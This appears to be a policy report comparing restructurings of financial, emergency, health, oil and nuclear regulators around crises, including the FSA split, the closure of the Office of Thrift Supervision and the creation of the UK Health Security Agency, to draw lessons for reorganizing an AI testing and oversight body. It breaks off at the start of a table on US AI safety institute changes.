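Later in 2006 Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act. The act kept FEMA in the department under the same name, gave it back responsibility for preparedness, and set requirements for its leaders. The department was still carrying out these changes in March 2007, less than three months before the next hurricane season. Jenkins (2007), in *Homeland Security*, thought the changes would address many of GAO's concerns if the department carried them out well, but noted that no major disaster had yet tested them.

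A senior official from the DHS Office of Inspector General told Congress in July 2007 that the "New FEMA" had made progress but was generally not fully prepared for a catastrophe (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2008). In 2008 the office told the Senate that building a highly qualified disaster workforce would take years. FEMA had about six months between hurricane seasons to work on its reorganization. An AI oversight body would have no such break, because AI developers release new models all year.

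## Financial regulators merged and split around crises

Financial regulators resemble AI oversight bodies more closely than FEMA does. They inspect private companies that know more about their own risks than the inspectors do and can pay much higher salaries. Britain merged its financial regulators into one and later split it in two. The United States closed one regulator and opened another on the same timetable. These cases offer a better chance than Katrina to judge whether the benefits of a merger or split outweigh the transition loss.

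| Restructuring | Decision | Completion | Time taken | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain creates a single regulator | May 1997 | December 2001 | 4½ years | Fairly calm for British banks |
| Britain splits it in two | June 2010 | April 2013 | Almost 3 years | Euro crisis |
| The US moves the work of a failed bank regulator to older agencies | July 2010 | July 2011 | 1 year | Bank failures falling from a peak |
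| The US creates a consumer regulator | July 2010 | January 2012, when it gets a director | 18 months | The same |

### Northern Rock and the merged regulator

In 1997 Britain's new Labour government decided to make a single agency responsible for almost all financial regulation. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over bank supervision from the Bank of England in June 1998 and received its full legal powers in December 2001. Čihák and Podpiera, in *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?*, count ten agencies before the merger and one after. The main argument for merging was that banks, insurers and investment firms had combined into conglomerates. A supervisor who sees only the bank can miss a danger to the whole group, and the group can sell a risky product through whichever of its companies has the most lenient regulator.

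There was also an argument for leaving bank supervision with the Bank of England. In theory, a central bank gets better information when it supervises banks, as *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank paper, explains. But the Bank of England's record was mixed. It had supervised BCCI, which closed in 1991 after an enormous fraud, and Barings, which collapsed in 1995.

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that grew quickly by borrowing from other financial institutions instead of relying on savers' deposits. That borrowing dried up in August 2007. When customers learned in September that the bank needed emergency help from the Bank of England, they queued to withdraw their savings. It was the first such run on a British bank since Victorian times. The government nationalized Northern Rock in February 2008.

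By then the FSA had supervised banks for more than nine years, so the disruption from the original merger had almost certainly passed. If the merger contributed to the failure, it did so through lasting effects on how the regulator worked.

The FSA's internal auditors examined its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 9, 2007. Much of what they found was neglect. According to *The blame game* (Moore, 2008), supervisors held eight regular "close and continuous" supervision meetings in those 31 months. Seven took place in 2007, and five of the eight were on a single day. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same months of 2007. In February 2006, FSA managers had lengthened the gap between full reviews of Northern Rock to three years, although the supervisors had proposed two.

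The managers who made that decision did not receive a proper financial analysis of the bank because nobody was required to give them one. Such an analysis might have shown them the bank's aggressive growth targets, thin profit margins and dependence on borrowed money, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The auditors could not fully reconstruct the decision because the supervisors had kept no formal records of important meetings.

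Staffing was thin too. *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*, in Accountancy Age, reported that the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, told Parliament that three of its more than 2,000 staff worked permanently on Northern Rock, though other teams visited the bank. The department for large banks had lost 20 staff in four years while its workload grew. According to *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008), the FSA thought it could manage with fewer but better supervisors. The same division was also dealing with several big takeovers and new international capital rules.

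The best evidence against blaming the merger is the comparison with other banks. The merger applied equally to every bank the FSA supervised, so it cannot explain why Northern Rock got so little attention. In 2007 the FSA held about six times as many meetings with the largest banks as with Northern Rock, and the auditors placed Northern Rock at the extreme end of the firms they reviewed.

However, the merger made one of the mistakes possible. Until June 2006, a department that mainly supervised insurers was responsible for Northern Rock. An internal reorganization then moved the bank to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group. Northern Rock was not grouped with other banks until February 2007. The Bank of England could hardly have made this mistake before 1998, since it did not supervise insurers.

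The FSA's internal reorganizations probably did more damage than the original merger. Three heads of department were responsible for Northern Rock during the review period, and none of them met its senior management. Accountancy Age's *FSA's mea culpa reveals a dysfunctional regulator*, citing The Guardian, described high staff turnover and regular organizational changes. This resembles the repeated restructuring that the Antwerp researchers studied. But the manager and the lead associate on the case, who were best placed to notice trouble, provided some continuity. That continuity was little use if they did not know what their job required, and the auditors found that the team did not properly understand "close and continuous" supervision.

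The review's obvious weakness is that the FSA was judging itself. Its board concluded that the general approach was sound but that staff had applied it badly, according to the press release in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. Sants had become chief executive only in July 2007. According to US Embassy London's *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock* (2008), British bankers told American diplomats that the review let Sants start with a clean slate, and that the failure was in the system itself. The FSA also maintained that better supervision might not have saved the bank, which may be true but was also convenient for the FSA.

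An internal review of one regulator was also unlikely to reveal much about the gaps between regulators. After 1998 the FSA supervised banks, the Bank of England could lend to them in an emergency, and the Treasury controlled public money. Pollock reports that the FSA assumed the Bank would never let a bank run out of cash. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, the three authorities had noticed in 2004 that they were badly prepared to handle a failing bank but did not treat this as a priority. Mayes and Wood conclude in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode* that the problem was practical implementation, not bad economic theory, and that relations between the authorities were crucial.

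Weak supervision and thin staffing therefore explain more of the failure than the merger does. Splitting responsibility for a failing bank between three authorities made the emergency harder to manage. In January 2008 the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty, but advised against dismantling the three-part arrangement. The committee wanted to give a single authority, other than the FSA, new powers to deal with failing banks. Parliament gave the Bank of England such powers in 2009 without abolishing any of the three authorities.

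### The Royal Bank of Scotland

The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in October 2008 is harder for defenders of the merged regulator to explain than that of Northern Rock, where supervisors had failed to follow the FSA's methods. RBS's supervisors had followed them, with one small exception, and the methods themselves were wrong. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) blames the bank's executives but acknowledges that the regulator's own approach was flawed. The government put £45.5 billion into RBS to prevent its collapse, and by December 2011 its stake was worth about £20 billion.

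Combining two jobs was partly to blame. Prudential regulation tries to keep firms solvent, and conduct regulation deals with how they treat customers. While banks looked healthy, complaints about mis-sold products seemed more pressing than the remote possibility of collapse. The FSA's senior managers gave low priority to checking whether banks had enough ready cash and put too few people on prudential work.

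Yet combining the jobs was only one reason for this. Another was that politicians wanted "light touch" regulation. In June 2005 the FSA's chairman assured Prime Minister Tony Blair that the agency used only a fraction of the resources that American regulators devoted to banks of similar size. The international capital rules were also dangerously weak. They set how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners, who absorb losses first. By the tougher definition that regulators adopted after the crisis, RBS had a capital ratio of about 2% at the end of 2007. Under the new standard, a bank like RBS must have at least 9.5% in normal times or face limits on the dividends it pays. A separate prudential regulator that applied the old rules would probably have let RBS take most of the same risks.

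### Abolishing the FSA during the euro crisis

In June 2010 a new British government announced that it would abolish the FSA. A Prudential Regulation Authority inside the Bank of England would supervise the soundness of banks and insurers, and a separate Financial Conduct Authority would supervise their conduct. The timing looked poor because Greece had needed its first bailout the month before, and when the new bodies opened in April 2013, Cyprus had just reopened its banks after closing them for almost two weeks. FSA staff had also had little time to settle after the previous reorganisation, which began in July 2007. The regulator had expected to finish merging and restructuring its units in October 2009, according to *FSA expects final operational changes by October*.

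In April 2012, eight months before Parliament passed the new law and a year before it took effect, the FSA divided its supervisors into a prudential group and a conduct group. Banks and insurers now dealt with two teams, each making its own judgments, while firms that would later have only the conduct regulator dealt with one. The FSA kept one board and one set of legal powers.

This gave staff a year to learn their new jobs while one board could still hear disputes between the teams. If neither group was responsible for a task, managers could assign it without changing the law. They could not compare the new structure with the old one, as they could have under dual running, because the old teams no longer existed. They also could not test how well the two groups would cooperate once they had separate boards and budgets.

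The FSA still lost its leader during the transition. Sants had agreed to stay and run the new prudential regulator, but left in June 2012, nine months before it opened. His departure is weak evidence of turnover among ordinary supervisors, whose knowledge of individual banks matters more from day to day.

The FSA kept working while it waited to close. The level of its fines more than trebled in the three years to December 2011, and the government announced its abolition halfway through that period. It also completed the RBS investigation, one of its most intensive. But fines and investigations deal with past misconduct, so they are weak evidence about whether supervisors were noticing new dangers.

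The Co-operative Bank is a more awkward case. In June 2013, two months after the split, the new prudential regulator announced that the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. Many of its bad loans came from a 2009 merger, so the FSA had supervised the bank throughout the transition without getting the problem fixed. It is equally plausible that the new regulator's narrower focus exposed the shortfall. The case shows that a serious weakness can persist during a long changeover, but it does not show that the changeover caused it.

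The benefits of the split are also hard to isolate. The FSA's report on RBS describes how supervision after the crisis gained more staff, better skills and closer attention to capital and cash, but these changes had all begun under the old structure. After the Northern Rock review, the FSA planned to recruit another 100 staff within a year. The report also recommended requiring formal approval for big bank takeovers, a rule change that did not need a new regulator.

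The split created a body that customer complaints would not distract from solvency. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, expected this to keep attention on solvency "even when most of the world assumes" that the danger is low. This benefit is plausible and could be worth years of disruption, but it appears mainly in quiet times, and in 2012 people were already alert to the risk of bank failures. The euro crisis was therefore little reason to hurry the split, and it was sensible to rehearse it first.

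### One American regulator closes and another opens

The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised savings and loan associations, American banks that mainly make mortgage loans. It oversaw IndyMac and Washington Mutual, which both failed in 2008, and the parent company of AIG, an insurer that the government rescued. American banks could partly choose their regulator by choosing their type of license. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. The office got its funding from fees on the companies it supervised, and Senate investigators found that Washington Mutual alone paid 12% to 15% of those fees.

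An office that may lose a large part of its income when a bank changes its license has a reason to be lenient with that bank, however good its staff are. Hiring more examiners would not have removed this incentive. Restructuring removed it by closing the office, though Congress could instead have changed how the office was funded.

Congress closed the Office of Thrift Supervision through the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis, which was signed on July 21, 2010. A year later, the office's work passed to the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, one that already regulated national banks and one that insured deposits. All three had existed for decades and had examiners, legal powers and working relationships, so they could act on the first day. The law barred them from laying off most of the transferred staff for 30 months. The office formally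 closed 90 days after the handover.

The timing also helped, because American bank failures were declining, from a peak of 157 in 2010 to 92 in 2011. Moving hundreds of examiners in the autumn of 2008, while Washington Mutual was failing, would have been much harder.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened on the day of the handover without a director, so it could not use its new powers. Dodd-Frank put the Treasury secretary in charge in the meantime, but only of functions under the part of the law that transferred work from older agencies. The new powers, such as supervising payday lenders and banning "abusive" practices, were in other parts. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve concluded in January 2011 that the secretary could not use them.

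The bureau lacked a director because its opponents in the Senate wanted to change its design. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators, enough to prevent a vote, said they would block any nominee unless Congress replaced the single director with a board and took more control of the bureau's budget. In December they blocked Obama's nominee, Richard Cordray. Obama appointed him in January 2012 without the Senate's approval. The Supreme Court later ruled that other appointments Obama had made the same day were invalid. By then the Senate had confirmed Cordray, and he had formally reapproved the bureau's earlier decisions.

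This delay was mostly lead time. No federal agency had routinely supervised payday lenders before, so their customers went without the protection Congress had promised but did not lose any they already had.

### Evidence from many countries

Individual cases cannot show whether merged regulators usually do better. Čihák and Podpiera, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tried to find out using data from 65 countries, mostly from 2000 to 2002. Twelve of these countries had one "fully integrated" supervisor for banks, insurers and securities markets.

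To measure quality, they used official assessments of how well each country followed the Basel Core Principles, the international standards for bank supervision. They gave each of 30 items a grade from 1 to 4, so a country could score between 30 and 120. They then estimated an equation of this kind:

$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{integrated} + c \times \text{income per person} + \text{error}$$

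Here "integrated" is 1 if a country has a single supervisor and 0 otherwise, so $b$ is how far countries with a single supervisor lead countries of similar income without one. The lead is much smaller after such adjustments.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Lead in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 4.6 |
| General quality of regulation in the country | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| Income per person | 4.7 | 4.7 |
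| Both | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Rich countries tend to have better bank supervision and are also more likely to have merged their supervisors. After controlling for income, the lead in supervision quality among countries with merged supervisors is no larger than its standard error, so the real difference could easily be zero.

Čihák and Podpiera found somewhat better results for integrated supervisors in insurance and securities than in banking. They compared four aspects of supervision in each industry across 36 countries, adjusting for income. Integrated supervisors had a statistically significant lead in two aspects for insurance, two for securities and none for banking. These results are suggestive, but only one of the four leads passed the usual 5% test, and the other three passed a looser 10% test. With 12 comparisons, about one would be expected to pass the looser test by chance.

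Mergers did not clearly save staff either. Between 1996 and 2003, the number of supervisory staff rose by 16% in 14 countries that merged their agencies in 1998–2002, compared with 23% across all 61 countries with data. Countries varied so much that this difference may mean nothing. The economists also saw no sign that countries with integrated supervisors had fewer banking crises, though they thought it was too early to tell.

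They warn that the results do not show causation, since countries with better supervisors may be more likely to merge them. Compliance with the Core Principles is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a country can follow them closely and still apply capital rules that are too weak, as the crisis soon showed.

There is less evidence on the changeover itself, but it is less favorable to mergers. In the IMF paper *Issues in the Unification of Financial Sector Supervision*, Abrams and Taylor (2000) say one of the most serious disadvantages of merging is the risk that officials will mismanage the change and reduce regulatory capacity. Čihák and Podpiera warn of losing good staff and of lobbyists using a new law to reopen questions the old one had settled. The fight over the consumer bureau's director later followed that pattern.

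Australia is Čihák and Podpiera's clearest example of a merger that weakened supervision during the transition. It merged its prudential supervisors in 1998 with an ambitious design and no phase-in period. A 2002 review by John Palmer, a former Canadian regulator, found that experienced people had left, and that the recruits who replaced them had to supervise several kinds of firm before they knew any of them well. Palmer concluded that this temporarily lowered the quality of supervision. HIH, a large insurer, collapsed in 2001 while the new body was still getting established. Čihák and Podpiera do not think the merger was a major cause, but weaker supervision is unlikely to have helped.

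The benefits of merging regulators can take longer to arrive than the losses. *International survey of integrated financial sector supervision* (de Luna Martinez and Rose, 2003), a World Bank survey of 15 countries, found that most had made only limited progress towards one of the main goals of merging, which was to apply consistent rules and methods to different kinds of firm. They had done more to align banks with securities firms than banks with insurers.

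If a merger reduced a regulator's output by a tenth for three years and then made it 5% more effective than before, the regulator would need another six years to make up the lost work, or nine in total. The FSA had its full powers for a little over eleven years. A merger with modest benefits is therefore worthwhile only if the government doesn't restructure the new body again for a long time.

Sweden is an exception to the rule against restructuring in a crisis. It merged its regulators in 1991, during a banking crisis that lasted from 1990 to 1993. *Integrated Financial Supervision* (Taylor and Fleming, 1999) judged the Scandinavian mergers a considerable success. But it was written several years later, when any transition loss would have passed, and Sweden was a small country with few agencies to combine.

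### Both merged and fragmented systems failed

In 2007 and 2008 large banks failed both in Britain, which had merged its financial regulators into one, and in the United States, which had kept many. Neither structure was enough to prevent a crisis. This doesn't show that structure makes no difference, because two countries are a tiny sample and the same shock hit both.

Britain's regulator, the FSA, let conduct work crowd out prudential work, while American banks could shop for a lenient supervisor. Fixing either of these structural faults might justify a reorganization. Both systems also relied on weak capital rules and too much faith in financial markets, which regulators could change without reorganizing. A government considering restructuring should therefore identify a benefit that its existing bodies cannot provide. Closing the Office of Thrift Supervision meets that standard fairly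 well, but splitting the FSA meets it less clearly because much of the improvement had begun before the split.

These cases probably understate what a good AI testing body could lose in a restructuring. While Britain dismantled the FSA, banks still legally had to hold a license, meet capital requirements and answer their supervisors' questions, even if those supervisors were distracted for a few months. Where AI testing is voluntary, a developer may face no obligation at all while its usual testers are occupied with a restructuring.

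The consumer bureau is a closer parallel than the FSA for an AI oversight body that would gain entirely new powers, because the bureau's main difficulty was getting permission to start. But payday loans changed little between 2010 and 2012, while AI is changing much faster. The British split took almost three years. In that time, AI time horizons would grow more than twentyfold, even at the slower pace METR measured up to 2025.

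## Health, oil and nuclear regulators reorganized in or after emergencies

People who oppose restructuring during an emergency often accept it before or after one. Five cases from health, offshore oil and nuclear power partly support them. Britain had a lot of trouble when it broke up a public health agency during a pandemic, as did the United States when it broke up an oil regulator during a spill. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator eighteen months after the Fukushima disaster with much less risk, probably because nearly all its reactors were idle. Whether the dangerous activity has stopped may therefore matter more than how long ago the emergency began.

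### Before a war: the Federal Security Agency

On April 25, 1939, more than two and a half years before the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt announced a new Federal Security Agency. It combined bureaus for health, education, employment and pensions. Congress had rejected a similar department the year before, but in April 1939 it gave Roosevelt limited power to reorganize agencies. Each plan he submitted took effect after 60 days unless both houses voted against it.

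The Public Health Service joined from the Treasury and the Office of Education from the Interior Department. The Social Security Board lost its independence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the closest of these to an AI oversight body, joined from the Agriculture Department in 1940. The Labor Department fought to keep its employment service and warned that moving it would lead to a "static, dying economic order". The economy soon boomed, but more because of the war than the reorganization.

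Cuéllar finds in *"Securing" the Nation* that most of the bureaus did well. The FDA kept its budget through the war, while many other domestic agencies faced cuts. The Public Health Service grew from 6,200 employees and about $25 million a year when it joined to 15,170 employees and $283 million in 1953. Prices roughly doubled over that period, so its budget grew about sixfold after inflation, and almost half of the 1953 money was for hospital grants.

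Roosevelt created two other large agencies at the same time, one for loans and one for public works. Both lost funding, and Roosevelt and then Congress abolished them within about ten years. All three agencies had the same head start on the war, so timing can't explain why only one flourished.

Cuéllar explains the move politically. Roosevelt had a tiny White House staff to supervise a growing number of bureaus. The new agency gave him a layer of loyal officials to oversee them, and those officials cared more about public health than the Treasury had. Roosevelt also presented health and welfare as part of national defense, which won over legislators who disliked social programs but supported the military. FDA officials, who had found the Agriculture Department unsympathetic, mostly welcomed the move.

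The security label also had a troubling side. During the war, the agency helped to resettle Japanese Americans, and the White House passed money through it for secret research on biological weapons. Because it was new and had few ties to Congress, the agency suited secret projects better than the War or Navy departments did. Legislators who put AI testing into a security agency might want to decide beforehand who can see its work.

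This case is weak evidence about transition loss. Budgets and staff numbers show that the bureaus grew, but they don't measure how well the bureaus inspected food or fought disease. The bureaus also moved more or less whole, which is less disruptive than breaking up a body or closing it. But the move came early enough that a year of disruption at the FDA would probably have ended before the United States entered the war.

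### During a pandemic: Public Health England

Staff at Public Health England learned from a Sunday newspaper in August 2020 that the government was going to abolish their agency. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, planned to merge it with NHS Test and Trace, which the government had set up in May to test people for COVID-19 and find their contacts. A separate office would take over the work of promoting healthier living. Public Health England was seven years old. A 2019 international index had ranked Britain second for epidemic preparedness.

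The main criticism of the agency was that it could not test enough people. It had developed one of the first working tests in January 2020. But Britain tested only 27,476 people between January 25 and March 11, while Germany was testing about 50,000 a day, according to *Public health by organizational fix?* (Weale, Hunter and colleagues, 2023). On March 12 the government stopped testing people outside hospitals. The health department then took over testing, and tests became available to everyone with symptoms only on May 18.

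The failure came five months before the reorganization, so the reorganization cannot have caused it. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) traced the halt in March to a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity. Hancock also blamed the agency's advice. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), he said the agency had advised against even trying to test on a large scale, though most Western countries shared the thinking behind that advice.

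A new organization may not have been the right remedy. The health department told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that public laboratories could handle only about 1,000 tests a day in 2019, and that Britain had no large diagnostics industry like Germany's. Closing an agency would not create such an industry. Weale and colleagues also doubt that the Treasury would have paid for mass testing in advance. The Treasury eventually allotted £37 billion to Test and Trace over two years, more than 60 times what Public Health England would have received.

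Adding a new body beside the old one is not easy in an emergency, as Test and Trace showed. In its first year it returned results too slowly and failed to prepare for the rise in cases that autumn. It also gave large contracts to private companies and bypassed local public health directors, who knew their areas better.

Critics said at the time that the merger would distract staff who were needed for the next wave of infections. Many also thought ministers wanted someone else to blame. Weale and colleagues reviewed the published evidence and interviewed 13 people, and all those from the public health community took this view. But the researchers also offer an innocent explanation, which is that once the government had created Test and Trace, it would have seemed odd to keep two separate organizations for fighting infectious disease. They conclude that neither explanation is adequate. There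 is clearer evidence that the merger was rushed. The government announced it first, then paid McKinsey consultants more than half a million pounds to work out the new agency's "vision, purpose and narrative".

The UK Health Security Agency was formally established on April 1, 2021 and began full operations on October 1, according to the National Audit Office's *Department of Health and Social Care Annual report and accounts 2021-22*. Omicron, a much more infectious variant of the coronavirus, arrived a month later and was a strong test of an agency that had just finished merging.

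By its own account the agency passed. Its chief executive, Jenny Harries, told MPs that it had mobilized immediately, with "a record-breaking expansion of testing". In the same letter, UKHSA's *UK Health Security Agency Annual Accounts 2021-22* (2023), Harries described an organization that was barely in control of its own administration:

- It had no advisory board or audit committee until after its first financial year had ended.
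- Nobody had settled its budget or remit until the end of March 2022, six months after it opened.
- About half of its finance staff were on temporary contracts or loans, and turnover was high across the agency.
- It introduced a new finance system in the month it opened.
- It took over stocks of equipment without a full count.

ICAEW's *NAO criticises governance at new health body* reported that the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) broke government guidance by having no board or audit committee. The head of the National Audit Office refused to give an opinion on the agency's accounts, something that had last happened in 2006, according to Owen (2023), in *UKHSA condemned by MPs for 'staggering' financial failings*. The agency could not properly account for £3.3 billion of stock from Test and Trace and had not been checking its books against its bank statements.

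MPs partly blamed the UK Health Security Agency's leadership. Their report criticized the appointment of a chief executive with no technical experience of some parts of running a complex organization, according to Social Care Today's *UK Health Security Agency established with weak financial controls, report shows* (2023). The Public Accounts Committee also complained in *UK Health Security Agency set up with no formal governance* that there was still no clear plan for a national emergency stockpile. The high staff turnover suggests poor morale, but the end of temporary pandemic jobs would have caused some of it anyway.

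The transition caused only some of these problems. Some of the accounting problems were older than the agency, and in February 2022 the government told it to wind down most testing. CHPI's *Is the UK better prepared for a pandemic*, an article from a health think tank, reports that this cut the agency's annual funding by £12 billion, or 85%, and that its staff fell by 60%. Any finance department would have struggled with this. But the agency lacked a board and a settled budget because it opened before its purpose was decided.

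The Omicron response suggests that a restructured body can keep its urgent work going by neglecting everything else. At the health agency, this neglect led to bad financial accounts. An AI testing body keeps confidential records of how to get past models' safeguards, and losing track of those during a restructuring would be considerably worse than keeping bad accounts.

August 2020 was also a lull in infections, when ministers could have believed that the worst was over. The second wave came that autumn, and staff at the old agency worked through it knowing that the agency was going to close.

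### During an oil spill: the Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income and enforced safety rules. These jobs conflicted because strict enforcement could delay drilling and reduce that income. In the Gulf of Mexico, the service had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities.

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and left the well leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico until July 15. On May 19, during the leak, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered that the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, be split into three bodies.

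Salazar announced the split quickly but carried it out in stages. The service got a new director and a new name in June, and revenue collection became a separate office that October. Leasing and safety enforcement stayed together under one director for another year, then became separate bureaus on October 1, 2011. That interim arrangement resembled Britain's rehearsal for splitting its financial regulator.

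The government also stopped deepwater drilling at the end of May 2010. A federal judge blocked the ban after less than four weeks, so Salazar issued a new one in July, which he lifted in October. The regulator used the pause to write stricter rules on well design and workplace safety. In February 2011 it approved the first new deepwater well that the ban had covered. But wells already producing kept producing, and companies could still drill in shallow water. In September 2010 a fire on a shallow-water platform forced 13 workers into the sea, and all of them survived.

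GAO was skeptical from early on. In February 2011 it added the Interior Department's management of oil and gas to its list of high-risk federal programs, partly because it doubted that the department could reorganize and do its normal work at the same time. Its later reports covered much the same problems:

- In 2012 it found that the department still had trouble hiring, training and keeping staff. The inspection database lacked key dates for about half of the violations found in the Gulf since 2000, so officials could not tell whether companies had fixed them promptly.
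- In 2014 it reported that low pay and slow hiring were still driving the staff shortages, although Congress had allowed higher pay for some engineers and geologists.
- In 2016 it found that the safety bureau, which was by then restructuring again, was still investigating accidents under policies from before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

GAO's findings show that restructuring did not fix these weaknesses, but not that it caused them, since most were older than the split. The split did remove a conflict of interest, which hiring more inspectors alone would not have done. But engineers who could earn far more at an oil company had the same reason to leave the new bureau as the old one.

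### After an accident: Three Mile Island

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was four years old when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Congress had created it by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its five commissioners shared authority. During the accident, they debated from Washington whether to advise an evacuation, with very little information. Their chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and Pennsylvania's governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

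President Carter appointed an inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it recommended replacing the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator. Carter kept the commission, replaced its chair, Joseph Hendrie, and proposed giving the chair more power. Under a plan that took effect in October 1980, the chair could run the agency's daily business and take charge alone in an emergency.

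This dealt with the most obvious fault, that nobody had been clearly in charge, though it hardly counts as restructuring. Carter got much of the benefit of a single administrator without asking staff to build a new agency while they were still dealing with the accident.

The halt was partial here too. The commission issued no new operating licenses for about eleven months, but most of the roughly 70 existing reactors kept running. Those plants still had to be watched, which was a good reason not to distract the inspectors.

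The United States has not had such a serious reactor accident since. The new chair's powers explain only a small part of this, because the commission also tightened its rules and put more inspectors at the plants, and the industry set up its own body to improve safety. The commission still made mistakes. It let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a shutdown, and when the plant did shut down in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

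### After Fukushima: a new regulator and idle reactors

Before the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japan's main nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry later called the accident man-made and described collusion between the regulator and the power companies. Parliament passed a law in June 2012 to create a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened that September.

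Japan's reactors shut down for routine maintenance, and the government and local authorities were unwilling to let them restart. By May 2012 all of them were idle, although Japan never formally banned nuclear power in these years. Two reactors restarted that summer and ran until September 2013.

The old regulator kept operating until the new one opened, and most of the new regulator's staff came from the old bodies. The authority spent its first ten months writing much stricter safety standards, which took effect in July 2013. No reactor restarted under them until August 2015, almost three years after the authority opened. If all 50 or so reactors had been running, taking that long would have left them under rules widely known to be inadequate.

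It was easier to make the authority independent by law than to give it expertise. When international experts reviewed it in 2016, they praised its independence and its quick work on the standards, but advised it to recruit more skilled staff and improve its inspections. These weaknesses are not very surprising, since most of its staff had worked for the discredited regulator.

### Comparing the five

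| Body | Timing | Was the dangerous activity halted? | Did the old body keep working? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Security Agency | Before US entry into the war | Not applicable | Yes, its bureaus moved largely intact | Budgets and staff grew; little evidence on performance |
| Public Health England | During the pandemic | No | Yes, for 14 months after the announcement | Successor expanded testing for Omicron but lost control of its accounts |
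| Minerals Management Service | From the middle of the spill | Partly: deepwater drilling for less than five months | Yes, under a new name | Conflict of interest removed; staffing and inspection problems continued |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | After the accident | Partly: no new licenses for about 11 months | Yes, with a stronger chair | Clearer command; safety improved for many reasons |
| Japan's nuclear regulator | After the accident | Almost entirely | Yes, until its successor opened | Stricter rules and more independence; shortage of skilled staff |

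Five cases cannot establish a rule, particularly when they were chosen because they are well known. A list like this also omits reorganizations made in anticipation of an emergency that never came. The timing column makes events look clearer than they were at the time. Roosevelt could not know when or whether the United States would enter the war, and British ministers in the summer of 2020 could not be sure whether they were in the middle of the pandemic or near its end.

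The outcomes are also hard to compare, because a budget, an audit opinion and an inspection database measure different things, and no one can observe how each body would have done had it not been reorganized. The two nuclear cases also involve large plants at known locations, which are much easier to monitor than a virus.

### Why a halt makes restructuring safer

The value of a halt does not depend only on these cases. A transition loss does harm only to the extent that there is something dangerous to oversee. Suppose a restructuring costs a body a fraction $d$ of its capacity for $T$ months, while a fraction $f$ of the dangerous activity continues. The extra activity that goes without oversight is then

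$$f \times d \times T$$

measured in months of normal activity. If a body loses 30% of its capacity for ten months and nothing stops, the result is like having no overseer at all for three months. If a halt stops 80% of the activity, it is like having none for about 18 days.

This assumes that all parts of the activity are equally dangerous. The American drilling ban stopped the riskiest part, so it probably reduced the danger by more than that part's share of the industry's work. Some danger also remains after everything stops. In August 2013, with nearly all of Japan's reactors idle, about 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water leaked from a storage tank at Fukushima.

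A halt that lasts until the new regulator is ready also gives companies a reason to supply information quickly and help it open, because delay costs them money. On the day Japan's standards took effect, four power companies applied to restart ten reactors. Companies that can keep working during a restructuring may instead gain from delay and confusion at the regulator.

The same incentive leads companies to press for an early restart. Both American drilling bans ended early. Japan's long halt led to fuel imports and higher electricity prices. A government that relies on a halt to give it time to restructure therefore has to allow for the halt ending before the restructuring is finished. It should also expect a rush of applications when work resumes, while the new body has the least experience.

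AI would be harder to halt than a reactor. Stopping new releases would leave existing models in use, much as old wells kept producing during the drilling ban, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Stopping releases would also not prevent accidents inside the companies, like the containment failures of summer 2026. A halt on training more capable models would be broader but harder to verify. An overseer can tell from the electricity grid that a reactor is idle, while checking that a data center is not training a new model takes technical skill and access. The government would need its existing testers for that work, so it could not assign them all to building the new agency.

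But even a partial halt could help, because testers who no longer faced a new model every few weeks could use the time to move to a new body and agree on its methods. Some proposals in Congress would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Such a limit would help a restructuring most if it stayed in force until the new regulator had shown that it could test the next model.

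## How AI safety institutes have been restructured since 2025

The US AI center cannot compel developers to do anything, but it has access that a successor would struggle to get. Developers often give its testers models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which makes it easier to find out how dangerous a model could be. The center's agreements with developers also support testing in classified settings, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the center.

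Since 2025 the US government has renamed its AI safety institute twice, rewritten its mission and brought in White House officials to help run it. The institute has lost two directors and had to pause some of its public reports. Restructuring caused some of these problems, but a small budget, frequent changes of director and shifts in White House policy probably caused more. Comparing the institute with Britain's, which also has a new name but has far more money, and with the European Union's AI Office, which has legal powers, helps to separate these causes.

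| Date | What happened to the US AI center | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Biden administration founds it as the US AI Safety Institute | New creation |
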